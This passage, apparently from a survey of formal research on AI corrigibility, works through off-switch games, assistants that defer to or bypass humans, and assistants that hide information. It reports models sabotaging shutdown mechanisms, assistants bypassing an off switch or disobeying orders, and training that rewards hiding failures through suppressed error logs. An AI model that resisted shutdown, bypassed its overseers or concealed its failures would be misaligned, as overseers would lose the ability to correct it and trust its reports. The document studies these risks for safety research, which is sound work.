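Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single programming error can stop an assistant from responding to what it learns from the human. The assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the assistant's code has a plus sign in place of the minus, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the assistant chooses the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ.

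The faulty assistant loses 50 in half of those cases, or 5% of all games. Even if every working assistant chooses correctly, the average is

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

It doesn't help to let the human order a shutdown after the assistant has started the risky action, because the faulty assistant is sure that continuing is worthwhile. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply, since it assumes that the assistant's belief about the reward is correct.

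Carey then considers an assistant hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The human can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it starts the risky one. This earns 1 with a working assistant and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty assistant can bypass the point where she could stop it, it will do so, and the average is negative again.

The obvious fixes also have problems. If the assistant gets a large reward for shutting down, it switches itself off even when it is working properly. The programmers could instead give the assistant, when it is shut down, whatever reward it would have received by continuing, an idea known as **utility indifference**. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the assistant's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the assistant can use the switch's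 parts for something else.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the reward function or the prior is wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe such a system but leaves the design open.

Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that, as far as Gleave knows, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never believed theirs worked under Carey's assumptions. Another comment on the post suggests giving the assistant many different models as hypotheses. That would help with errors that one of the models allows for, but less with a bug in the code that compares them. An off switch is supposed to work after other safeguards have failed, so I think Carey is right that it shouldn't depend on all of them being correct.

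### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In the off-switch game, an assistant that waits gives the human the final decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies an assistant that can disobey an order after hearing it. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that an action is good, and the shopkeeper, who errs 10% of the time, tells it to stop. As with her unexpected answer about her photographs, the assistant still thinks its original view is 68% likely to be right. Going ahead has an average value of about 3.6, so it disobeys.

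Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, an assistant that acts on inferred preferences does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. The first assistant obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If she makes more mistakes, she eventually gains more from its disobedience, but the assistant takes longer to learn from her orders because they are noisier evidence.

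Milli and colleagues also simulated assistants whose models left out features of an action that might matter to the human, or included irrelevant ones. An assistant that didn't know about some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. An assistant that considered extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that followed every order. They therefore recommend erring toward models with too many features rather than too few.

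They also propose a trial period in which the assistant obeys every order while it checks its model. The check uses maximum likelihood, a simple learning method that picks the preferences that make her orders most probable. If the model is correct, an assistant using this method should almost always agree with the first order it receives. If it often disagrees with first orders during the trial, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

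Carey describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose the assistant can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same action. When the human repeatedly chooses the good one, the assistant sees the same action each time, predicts it perfectly and passes the trial. It then takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the assistant would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

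### Learning from a person's choices

So far, the assistant's belief has simply been a number such as 60%. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive it from data. In a **signalling game**, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player acts on it. Here the message is a set of choices:

1. The human compares pairs of options, such as recipes for risotto, and sometimes makes mistakes.
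2. The assistant uses her choices to estimate how much she values each option and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. It considers replacing her present option with a new one. It can make the change, leave things as they are, or let her decide.

The results match those of the original game:

| | Assistant is uncertain about her values | Assistant is certain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring is always best | Deferring is as good as the best alternative |
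| She sometimes errs | Depends on its uncertainty and her error rate | Deferring is never best |

If an assistant is penalised for sending messages and is already certain of someone's preferences, it won't defer to her even if she never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep her off switch shouldn't penalise the assistant for contacting her. They also prove that honest choices are her best message when her only limitation is that she can't distinguish between options of similar value. If she makes random errors, however, she might do better by misleading the assistant if she knew in advance that she would later make the wrong decision.

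Benavoli and colleagues tested four ways for an assistant to learn a human's values from 30 noisy choices, using 1,000 simulations. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of those values never deferred. The three methods that also tracked uncertainty led to similar decisions, although some were much cruder than others. So the assistant needs some measure of its uncertainty, but it doesn't have to be exact. They take this as an argument against assistants built on neural networks that give only point predictions. The argument doesn't apply to all neural networks, since REVOIR, for example, uses one and still tracks its uncertainty.

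### Options she can't rank

Some apparent human error may come from the way the assistant asks. Suppose the shopkeeper has to choose between keeping old customer records, which improves her service, and deleting them, which protects her customers' privacy. If she has no fixed way to weigh service against privacy, she may choose service on Monday and privacy on Tuesday. An assistant that assumes she has a single scale of value will wrongly treat the reversal as a mistake, and if it is also certain of her values, it will stop deferring to her.

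Benavoli and colleagues prove a version of this in a longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). They add that RLHF usually forces people into the same kind of choice. They propose allowing incomplete preferences, so that the human can say neither option is better. The assistant then learns a separate value for each criterion, such as service and privacy. With this change, they recover the earlier result that an assistant has no reason to bypass a human who never errs.

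The recovered result is weaker than the original because it covers only cases where one course of action is better on every criterion. In other cases, the assistant has no ranking to act on. Averaging over possible outcomes can also give the assistant a reason, again, not to ask. Suppose it thinks a change to the shop is equally likely to add 10 to service and take 1 from privacy, or the reverse. On average, the change adds 4.5 to each, but a shopkeeper who approves only changes that improve both would refuse it in either case.

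### Putting the off switch first

Benavoli and colleagues also consider shutdown orders directly, citing experiments in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A designer could add a bonus for obeying a shutdown order, but enough unfinished work would outweigh any fixed bonus. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, eleven unfinished tasks are enough.

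Benavoli and colleagues propose a **lexicographic** ordering instead, which works like alphabetical order. The assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. It considers the task only to break ties, so no gain on the task can justify resisting a shutdown. The assistant also has no reason to switch itself off when the human wants it on. Because such an ordering is hard to learn from examples of people's choices, they recommend building it into the assistant.

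Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also ranks deference and access to the switch above the task reward, and proves guarantees for games with several steps where players don't see everything. These designs don't rely on uncertainty alone to make an assistant accept shutdown, but the assistant must still recognise a shutdown order and know which action carries it out. Carey's assistant, which confuses two actions, would fail at that.

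## Deferring when each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the proposed action, but the shopkeeper and her agent each know things the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in the **partially observable off-switch game**. They find that an assistant with exactly the human's goals sometimes does best by not asking her, even if she reasons perfectly.

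### The game

The game has one round:

1. Chance picks the state of the world, and each player receives a private observation that may reveal only part of it.
2. The assistant acts at once, switches itself off, or waits for the human.
3. If the assistant waits, she either lets it act or switches it off.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

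Both players know the rules, including how likely each state and observation is. The payoff doesn't depend on who made the decision, so asking does not itself lower it. The original off-switch game is the special case in which the state is what the human wants, she sees it, and the assistant sees nothing.

### Deleting files with the right code

In the File Deletion Game, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns:

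| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, approving earns 3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it earns −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she approves. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

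Her decisions about legacy code are exactly the wrong way round. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it works, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. She can't avoid this, because she doesn't know which code she is judging. The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code:

| Assistant's policy | Her best response to a question | Average payoff |
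|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Approve on 2.0 only | 1 |
| Never ask, always run the code | – | 1/2 |
| Run modern code, ask about legacy | Approve on 1.0 only | 3/4 |
| Run legacy code, ask about modern | Approve on 2.0 only | 7/4 |

The last row is the only optimal policy pair. In it, the assistant asks only about modern code, so if she knows this, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. She is then certain that approving would crash her computer on version 1.0 and that the code will work on version 2.0. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. In this game she would make the same choices without making this inference, so the whole gain of 3/4 comes from running legacy code on version 1.0.

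### When one side knows everything the other knows

The problem is simpler when one player knows everything the other knows. Garber and colleagues call a player's observations **redundant** if they add no information about the state to what the other player has observed. For instance, if the shopkeeper has read a whole log and the agent has seen only its last page, the agent's observations are redundant.

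If one player's observations are redundant given the other's, some optimal policy pair leaves every decision to the better-informed player, even if neither player knows the full state. In that pair, the assistant always waits for the human if its own observations are redundant, and never waits if the human's are.

If the human sees everything the assistant sees, the assistant loses nothing by waiting for her, because she can work out what it would have done and produce the same result by approving or refusing. Always waiting is also optimal if the assistant sees only a noisy version of what she sees. If it saw her exact observation instead, the best possible payoff would be at least as high, and always waiting would achieve it. An assistant that always waits doesn't use its observation, so it gets the same payoff with the noisy one.

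People often use an assistant because it can find out things they can't. In that case, its observations are not redundant, so this guarantee no longer applies.

### Better information, fewer questions

It would be natural to expect the assistant to wait more often as the human learns more. A variant of the File Deletion Game shows that this can fail. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

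| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she approves. If it is 1, running type A earns −0.5 on average and running type B earns −1, so she should refuse either type. The assistant cannot improve on her decisions, so it always waits. They earn (3 + 3) / 6 = 1 on average.

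Now suppose she can see the full version number. She still refuses on version 1.0, but she approves on 1.1, because proposals there are worth +0.5 on average. If the assistant kept asking about everything, the payoff would rise to 7/6. But she would then approve type A on version 1.1, where it loses 2, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it gains 1. If the assistant instead runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, it also collects the gain on version 1.0, and the payoff rises to 8/6, or 4/3. Half of the improvement comes from her better decisions and half from the assistant asking less.

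Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three cases apart goes ahead when there are many bugs, since everyone then gains, and asks otherwise. It earns 11/6 on average. An assistant that can't distinguish "some" from "many" asks only when there are few. It accepts the expert's loss of 1 to get her gain of 2, and the average falls to 5/3.

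Garber and colleagues explain these results through the set of states in which the action goes ahead. Each pair of policies produces one such set, and limited information rules out many sets. In the three-version game, the best set contains every state except the one where the action lowers the payoff by 5. The policies can produce this set only if she sees the full number, rather than just the first digit, and the assistant runs type A without asking. In the bug example, the assistant has to ask more questions to produce the set that better information makes available.

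Giving either player more information therefore never lowers the best payoff, because the old policies remain available, but it can make the assistant defer more or less often. These examples show that a designer can't assume a better-informed user will keep more control, though Garber and colleagues leave open how often real tasks have this structure.

A less detailed signal can be better if it combines what the two sides know. In the File Deletion Game, a light showing only whether the code fits the computer would let the human earn (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, even if she no longer saw the version number. Garber and colleagues give a similar example in which the payoff rises from 3/4 to 1.

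### What messages change

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the human what it has found. Garber and colleagues let each player send the other one word from a fixed list before anyone acts, and sending a word does not itself change the payoff. Because the players share the payoff, neither gains by misleading the other. This would not hold if the assistant had aims of its own.

In the File Deletion Game, the assistant needs only two words, "legacy" and "modern", to tell the human what it has seen. If it reports this and always waits for her decision, she approves exactly when the code fits her version, and their payoff is 2. If she tells the assistant her version instead, it can decide alone, and their payoff is also 2. In general, when one player can report everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without lowering the payoff. A designer who wants the human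 to stay in charge should therefore make sure the assistant can report fully to her.

A longer list of words never lowers the best payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones. But a list that is longer and still too short can sharply reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct a family of games to prove this, and the table below is one of them, with three payoffs changed to break a tie between optimal policies. The agent has one of three jobs to propose, and the shop is in one of four equally likely situations that only the shopkeeper can recognise:

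| | Rare job 1 (10%) | Rare job 2 (10%) | Routine job (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +50 | −100 | −2.5 |
| Situation 2 | −100 | +50 | −2.5 |
| Situation 3 | −100 | −100 | +3.75 |
| Situation 4 | +100 | +100 | +12.5 |

Without messages, the agent always waits. A question could be about any of the jobs, and the rare ones can do so much damage that she approves only in situation 4. The average payoff is 7.5.

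With two words, the agent can tell her which rare job it means, so she can also approve job 1 in situation 1 and job 2 in situation 2. But that leaves no word for the routine job. If the agent used one of the same two words to ask about that job, she would again be unsure what she was approving, and the average payoff would be 9.5. Doing the routine job without asking gives an average of 9.75, so the agent goes from always waiting to waiting 20% of the time. With a third word, always waiting is optimal again, and the average payoff rises to 10.75.

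Garber and colleagues can bring the share of cases in which the agent waits as close to zero as they like by making the two unusual jobs rarer and scaling up their payoffs to match.

Restricting what the human can say may also reduce waiting. In another of their games, the assistant waits 40% of the time if she can send one of two words and 20% if she can send none, and the payoff falls from 1.3 to 1. Without her message, the assistant can't tell when acting is safe, so it switches itself off instead of taking over the decisions, and waits for her only after one particular observation. "Waiting less" in these theorems can therefore mean that the assistant is more cautious or that it is more independent, and only greater independence threatens her control.

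### A human who doesn't read the signal

So far we have assumed that the human works out what the assistant's behaviour implies. Garber and colleagues also study a human who judges every proposal by her own observation alone, as if the assistant would have asked in any case. In support of this model, they cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead. This human's policy and the assistant's best response to it are also quick to compute. By contrast, deciding whether any pair of policies can reach a given payoff is NP-complete even in this one-round game, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

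With such a human, the assistant still runs legacy code and type A without asking. In both file-deletion games, she makes the same choices whether or not she reads the signal. The difference is that learning more can now make her worse off. Take this game, with all six cases equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Version 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Version 3 | −4 | −4 |

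Suppose she can tell only whether she has version 3. If she doesn't have it, a proposal is worth +1/4 on average, so she approves. The assistant can predict this, so it asks for approval when it has type A and switches itself off when it has type B. On average, they earn (1 + 2) / 6 = 1/2.

If the human learns the exact version, she starts refusing on version 2, because an average proposal there is worth −1/2. She doesn't take into account that the assistant would have held back the harmful type B. She and the assistant now gain only on version 1, and the average falls to 1/3. A human who understood the assistant would know that when it asks, the proposal is type A. She would approve it on version 2 and still earn 1/2.

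An assistant could therefore serve such a person better by showing her less, which is related to the interference with human observations that Emmons and colleagues study. Giving the assistant more information never does harm here, because her fixed way of deciding is part of the assistant's environment.

Ignoring the signal can do more damage when asking lowers the shared payoff. In an example by Tong, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed, and its sensors show that a bracket will give way. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of such a fault at 30%. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would reduce the shared payoff by 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even though it knows the retrieval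 will do harm.

If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop it. The robot can't be sure that she minds such accidents, but asking would be worthwhile if it thought the chance that she does was more than 100/840, or about 12%. That threshold would not depend on how rare faults are. Without the shared understanding, she would stop the robot only if she already thought a fault more than 34% likely.

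Tong concludes that designers should make questions credible, for example by having the assistant ask rarely. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, who approve nearly all of its requests, may have learned that a request is weak evidence of danger. If so, they will give little attention to a warning that looks like any other request.

### Is it worth waiting anyway?

An optimal policy pair maximises the human's own payoff, so it isn't obvious why anyone should object if the assistant asks less. Garber and colleagues reply that it is useful to know when assistants avoid shutdown, whether or not avoiding it is bad. That is a good reason to study the question, but not to prefer an assistant that waits. Their stronger argument is that the payoff in the model may leave out part of what the human cares about, because formal payoff functions can't express some complex preferences. An assistant that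 bypasses her to maximise an incomplete payoff may do something she would have prevented.

Waiting helps in that case only if she would have decided differently. Suppose legacy code also erases some logs on version 1.0, a loss the payoff function omits. An assistant that always waited would have asked, and she would have refused, but only because the code might have been modern. If the logs were worth more than 3 to her, waiting would have been better. But if the code erased the logs on version 2.0 instead, she would have approved it unless she knew that. Always waiting reduces the average payoff in the File Deletion Game by 3/4, and it prevents only the losses from actions she happens to refuse.

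That trade-off disappears when the assistant can say which code it has, because always waiting then earns 2, more than the 7/4 it could earn by acting alone on legacy code. The difficult cases are those where the human, like the shopkeeper, wouldn't understand a full report.

Nayebi accepts this loss to keep the human in control. The design scores the assistant +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and gives this score the most weight. The scores for keeping the switch working, telling the truth and avoiding lasting side effects come next, and the task score comes last. In a version of Garber and colleagues' game where the assistant can send messages, Nayebi proves that an assistant with these scores always waits, whatever each side has observed. The truthfulness score doesn't require it to volunteer information, because staying silent isn't lying. Only the task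 score gives it a reason to mention which code it has.

Nayebi also proves that an assistant can meet these standards and still leave the human worse off. If the shopkeeper approves every deletion without looking and one folder in ten matters, she loses 1 on average even though the agent always waits for her. To guarantee a benefit, she must refuse whenever refusal looks better given what she knows, and switching the assistant off must do no harm on average. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so they would not have met the first condition.

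### One round, free questions and a shared payoff

Garber and colleagues assume that asking does not reduce the payoff. If each question instead reduces it by c, an assistant in the File Deletion Game that reports which code it has and always waits earns 2 − c. One that runs legacy code and asks only about modern code earns 7/4 − c/2, which is more when c exceeds 1/2. Good communication therefore preserves deference only when c is small.

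The game also ends after one decision. If the same two players repeated it on the same computer, her first answer about modern code would reveal her version. If the version is all she knows, the assistant would then know everything she does, and by the theorem on redundant observations it would never need to ask again. But the shopkeeper keeps learning things that her agent doesn't, such as what her accountant asked for this morning, so her agent would be wrong to stop asking after one answer.

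The shared payoff matters most for the results about messages. An assistant rewarded for running code would have a reason to say whatever gets the human's approval, so its questions and reports would no longer convey the same information. The human must also know the assistant's policy to infer anything from a question, and a first-time user doesn't know it.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) returns to a human who knows the true payoffs but adds a second assistant. If the value of both assistants' actions together is the sum of their separate values, assistants that would each wait for the human when alone also wait as a pair. Otherwise, they may stop waiting when paired.

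## When a helpful assistant limits what the human sees

In the games so far, the rules fixed what the shopkeeper could observe. In practice, her agent also affects what she sees, because it chooses which files to list, whether to log an error and how much of a long output to pass on. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant with exactly the human's goals would ever do best by showing her less, and found three reasons why it might.

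### What counts as showing less

The **partially observable assistance game** keeps the states, actions, hidden θ and shared reward of the basic game. It adds a set of possible observations for each player and a function that gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both players' actions. The assistant's action can therefore change what the human sees even if it changes nothing else.

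Emmons and colleagues compare signals using **garbling**. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce it from the other by a fixed procedure, which may involve chance. For example, anyone with a list of the files in a folder can count them, so the count is a garbling of the list. The list is strictly more informative because nobody can rebuild it from the count.

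An action is **observation-interfering** if some other action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the human a strictly more informative signal. Installing a program with its error messages switched off is interference if the installation would run identically with them on. Deleting an old log to free disk space is not interference, because it also changes the disk.

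Interference doesn't have to mislead anyone. If the shopkeeper knows her agent's policy, she can allow for what it hides and still assign accurate probabilities, although she will be less certain. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for this reason.

### Hiding the versions that won't work

The first reason is to pass on something only the assistant knows. In the paper's example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some are available, and some of those are compatible with her other software. Only the assistant knows which are compatible. It can hide any set of versions from the list, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. All of them except hiding nothing interfere with what she sees. She then picks a version, which earns 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

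Suppose four versions are available and one is compatible. If the human picks at random from the full list, she earns 0.25 on average. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, she earns 1. In this game, the assistant interferes with what she sees in every optimal policy pair, and she can take the list at face value.

This is consistent with the standard theorem that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because the shorter list contains information that the full list doesn't. For example, if versions A and B are both available but exactly one is compatible, the full list always reads "A, B", which doesn't show which one works. If the assistant hides the incompatible version, the list reads "A" when A works and "B" when B works. An assistant that always hid B would only remove information. The definition of an interfering action doesn't distinguish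 between these two cases because it applies to each action separately.

Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition that applies to the assistant's whole policy. A policy interferes only if another policy with the same effects would give a more informative signal to a human who knows which policy the assistant follows. By this standard, hiding the incompatible versions isn't interference. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without interference in this sense. If an optimal policy does interfere, the assistant can switch to the more informative one. The human can then garble the new signal herself and act as before, so the pair gets the same reward.

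If a version is missing from the filtered list, however, she can't tell whether it is unavailable or merely incompatible. This doesn't affect the payoff in this game, but it would matter if she were willing to upgrade her other software.

### When there is no need to hide anything

If the assistant has no private information, some optimal policy pair contains no interfering actions. In the paper's logging example, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the expected reward from running it is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the log shows her whether the installation failed. She then runs the experiment only after a success and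 gets 0.5 on average, so it is optimal for the assistant to reveal its errors.

An assistant with private information doesn't need to interfere either, if it can send the human everything it has observed. In the CUDA example, it could tell the shopkeeper which versions work. Emmons and colleagues say this may not be enough in practice, because messages take time and effort to read and the human may not understand them. Both problems apply to the shopkeeper, who would find a short list easier. But a full list with the incompatible versions greyed out would be nearly as easy to use and would hide nothing, so the example is a weak argument for removing the incompatible versions.

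### A false choice that reveals a preference

The second reason to interfere is to learn what the human wants. In the paper's example, a user chooses between two machines on a computing cluster. Each uses either GPUs or CPUs, and the CPUs are made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether a machine uses GPUs or CPUs and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant must choose a machine for her, and its choice earns 10 if the machine is the type she prefers and 0 if not.

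Suppose both machines on offer now are CPU machines, one of each brand. She picks her favourite brand and earns 1, but the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs. If both types are equally likely to be her favourite, the assistant's later choice earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. The assistant could instead make one of the machines look like a GPU machine. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers, and the later choice earns 10. She gets her preferred brand only half the time, so the total averages 10.5.

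This is interference even when judged by the whole policy. Some optimal policy pairs avoid it, but they need an odd convention, such as her picking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, whatever she thinks of the two brands. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible for a human who chooses what is best for her now. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't help, because she is the one who has the missing information. If both can send messages freely, some optimal policy pair has no interference and lets her act naturally.

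The assistant could instead ask her what she prefers. Her preference is fixed in this game, so one question is enough. This avoids the burden Emmons and colleagues object to, which is asking before each of many decisions. If asking lowers the reward by c, the total is 11 − c, which is better than the false choice whenever c is below 0.5. An assistant that fakes options also risks losing the trust that makes her later choices informative, and the example doesn't count that loss.

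### A summary that leads to fewer mistakes

The third reason applies even when neither side has private information. A user must choose between two options for a terminal command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which option is better. If she sees the summary, she values the better option at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

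A perfectly rational user would choose correctly with either, but a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 sometimes gets it wrong:

- With the full page, she picks the better option 99.9% of the time if it is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time if it is worth 1. Her average reward is (7 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.731) / 2, or about 3.86.
- With the summary, she picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average reward of 4 × 0.982, or about 3.93.

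The summary does better because it hides that the choice sometimes matters little, so she doesn't become careless. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long page. This is plausible, but the calculation doesn't include reading difficulty.

The advantage depends on how error-prone she is, and not in the direction one might expect:

| β | Full page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
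| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Below a β of about 0.77, the full page is better. A very erratic user often chooses wrongly even when 7 is at stake, which is when knowing the exact value helps her most. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any such decision, extra information does no harm if β is small enough. If the information affects only how much better the best option is, not which option is best, hiding it helps once β is large enough.

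An assistant would therefore need a good estimate of β to know whether to hide the values, and in this example it could gain only a little by hiding them. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) gives another case in which an error-prone user is better off with a less informative signal. It also warns that a withholding rule designed for a fully rational user can perform much worse when the user makes mistakes.

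### How much should an assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding options both conveys information and destroys it. The game has five products, each with two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's value is their sum. The human sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products, then hides a fixed number of products from her. She picks one of the rest by a Boltzmann rule based on the quality she sees. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

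The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The average reward at the two extremes of β can also be calculated exactly:

| Human | Second qualities the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0 | **1.33** | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Perfectly rational | 2 | 1.33 | **1.35** | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Perfectly rational | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | **1.42** | **1.42** | 1.33 |
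| Chooses at random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | **1.21** |

The simulations also show that the assistant should hide more products the more it knows that the human doesn't, and none if it knows nothing extra. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. But hiding products is a crude way to communicate, because a rational human would earn more if the assistant could tell her all five qualities it sees. She would then earn about 1.48 on average, which is more than she could earn with any amount of hiding.

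No people took part in that work, but related experiments suggest that limiting people's options can help them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. Those whose choices an AI system narrowed did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI system by itself. The system limited what people could do rather than what they could see, though hiding a software version from a list has much the same effect.

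*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tests withholding information more directly. Its method estimates how much a piece of information would improve a person's decision, and shows the information only if the estimated improvement is large enough. On benchmark datasets, the method worked better than showing everything or showing nothing. In two user studies, it could also produce better decisions than letting people choose what to see, but the advantage varied between tasks.

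### When training rewards a clean log

An assistant that hides things for the user's benefit is hard to tell apart from one that hides its failures. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* how RLHF can produce the latter. In their model, people compare records of an assistant's work but see only part of what happened. They form a belief about the rest and prefer whichever record looks better, so training favours the policy that looks best to them.

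Their main example is again an assistant installing CUDA, this time after installing a graphics driver. The driver alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4. The assistant can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, and if it hides a failure this way, the total is −4 − r, where r is how much the user dislikes the concealment. A log with no mention of CUDA could then mean that the assistant never tried to install it or that it hid a failure. If she assigns probability p to a hidden failure, the silent log looks to her as if it is worth

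(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r).

An honest error message looks like −4 to the human. A silent log looks better whenever p, the probability she assigns to it concealing a failure, is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 5, training rewards the assistant for hiding failures unless she suspects that more than half of all silent logs conceal one. If she puts the probability at 20%, a hidden failure looks like −1 to her, but its true value is −9.

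Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**: the assistant looks better because people overestimate its work more. They also describe the opposite problem, **overjustification**, in which the assistant gives up real value to prove that it did well. In a second example, installing Python is worth 1, adding the package NumPy raises the total to 6, and failing to add it lowers the total to 0. A successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on a long log, which the user dislikes and which lowers the reward by 1.

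If the installation works 90% of the time, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly, which earns 5.4 on average, but RLHF never selects it. If the user thinks silence means success more than 70% of the time, the assistant looks best to her if it skips NumPy and lets her assume it is installed. If she is less trusting, it looks best if it produces the long log.

A policy's average apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks best without being best must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the best policy. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that RLHF wrongly prefers to the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

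In the earlier logging example, the assistant did best by revealing its errors because its reward depended on the real outcome, not on how the log looked. The user's knowledge also matters, because if she knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her estimates of its value would be correct on average. Lang and colleagues consider such a user unrealistic.

One remedy is for the training method to account for what people couldn't see. In three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a worse policy, this approach led to the best one, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It can fail because some outcomes look identical to the user. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her feedback can't show that she values the two differently. The method also requires a model of what she believes.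 *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler step of training the reward model only on what she saw, if the model is no better than she is at interpreting it. This keeps the model from linking her approval to events hidden from her.

Even a complete record of the work may not be enough for a human to judge it, because some consequences come later. The shopkeeper might approve a deletion after reading every line of the log without realising that she will need the file at tax time. *RLHS* (2025) separates this problem from hidden information and proposes showing people a simulation of the consequences before collecting their feedback.

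### Does this happen in trained models?

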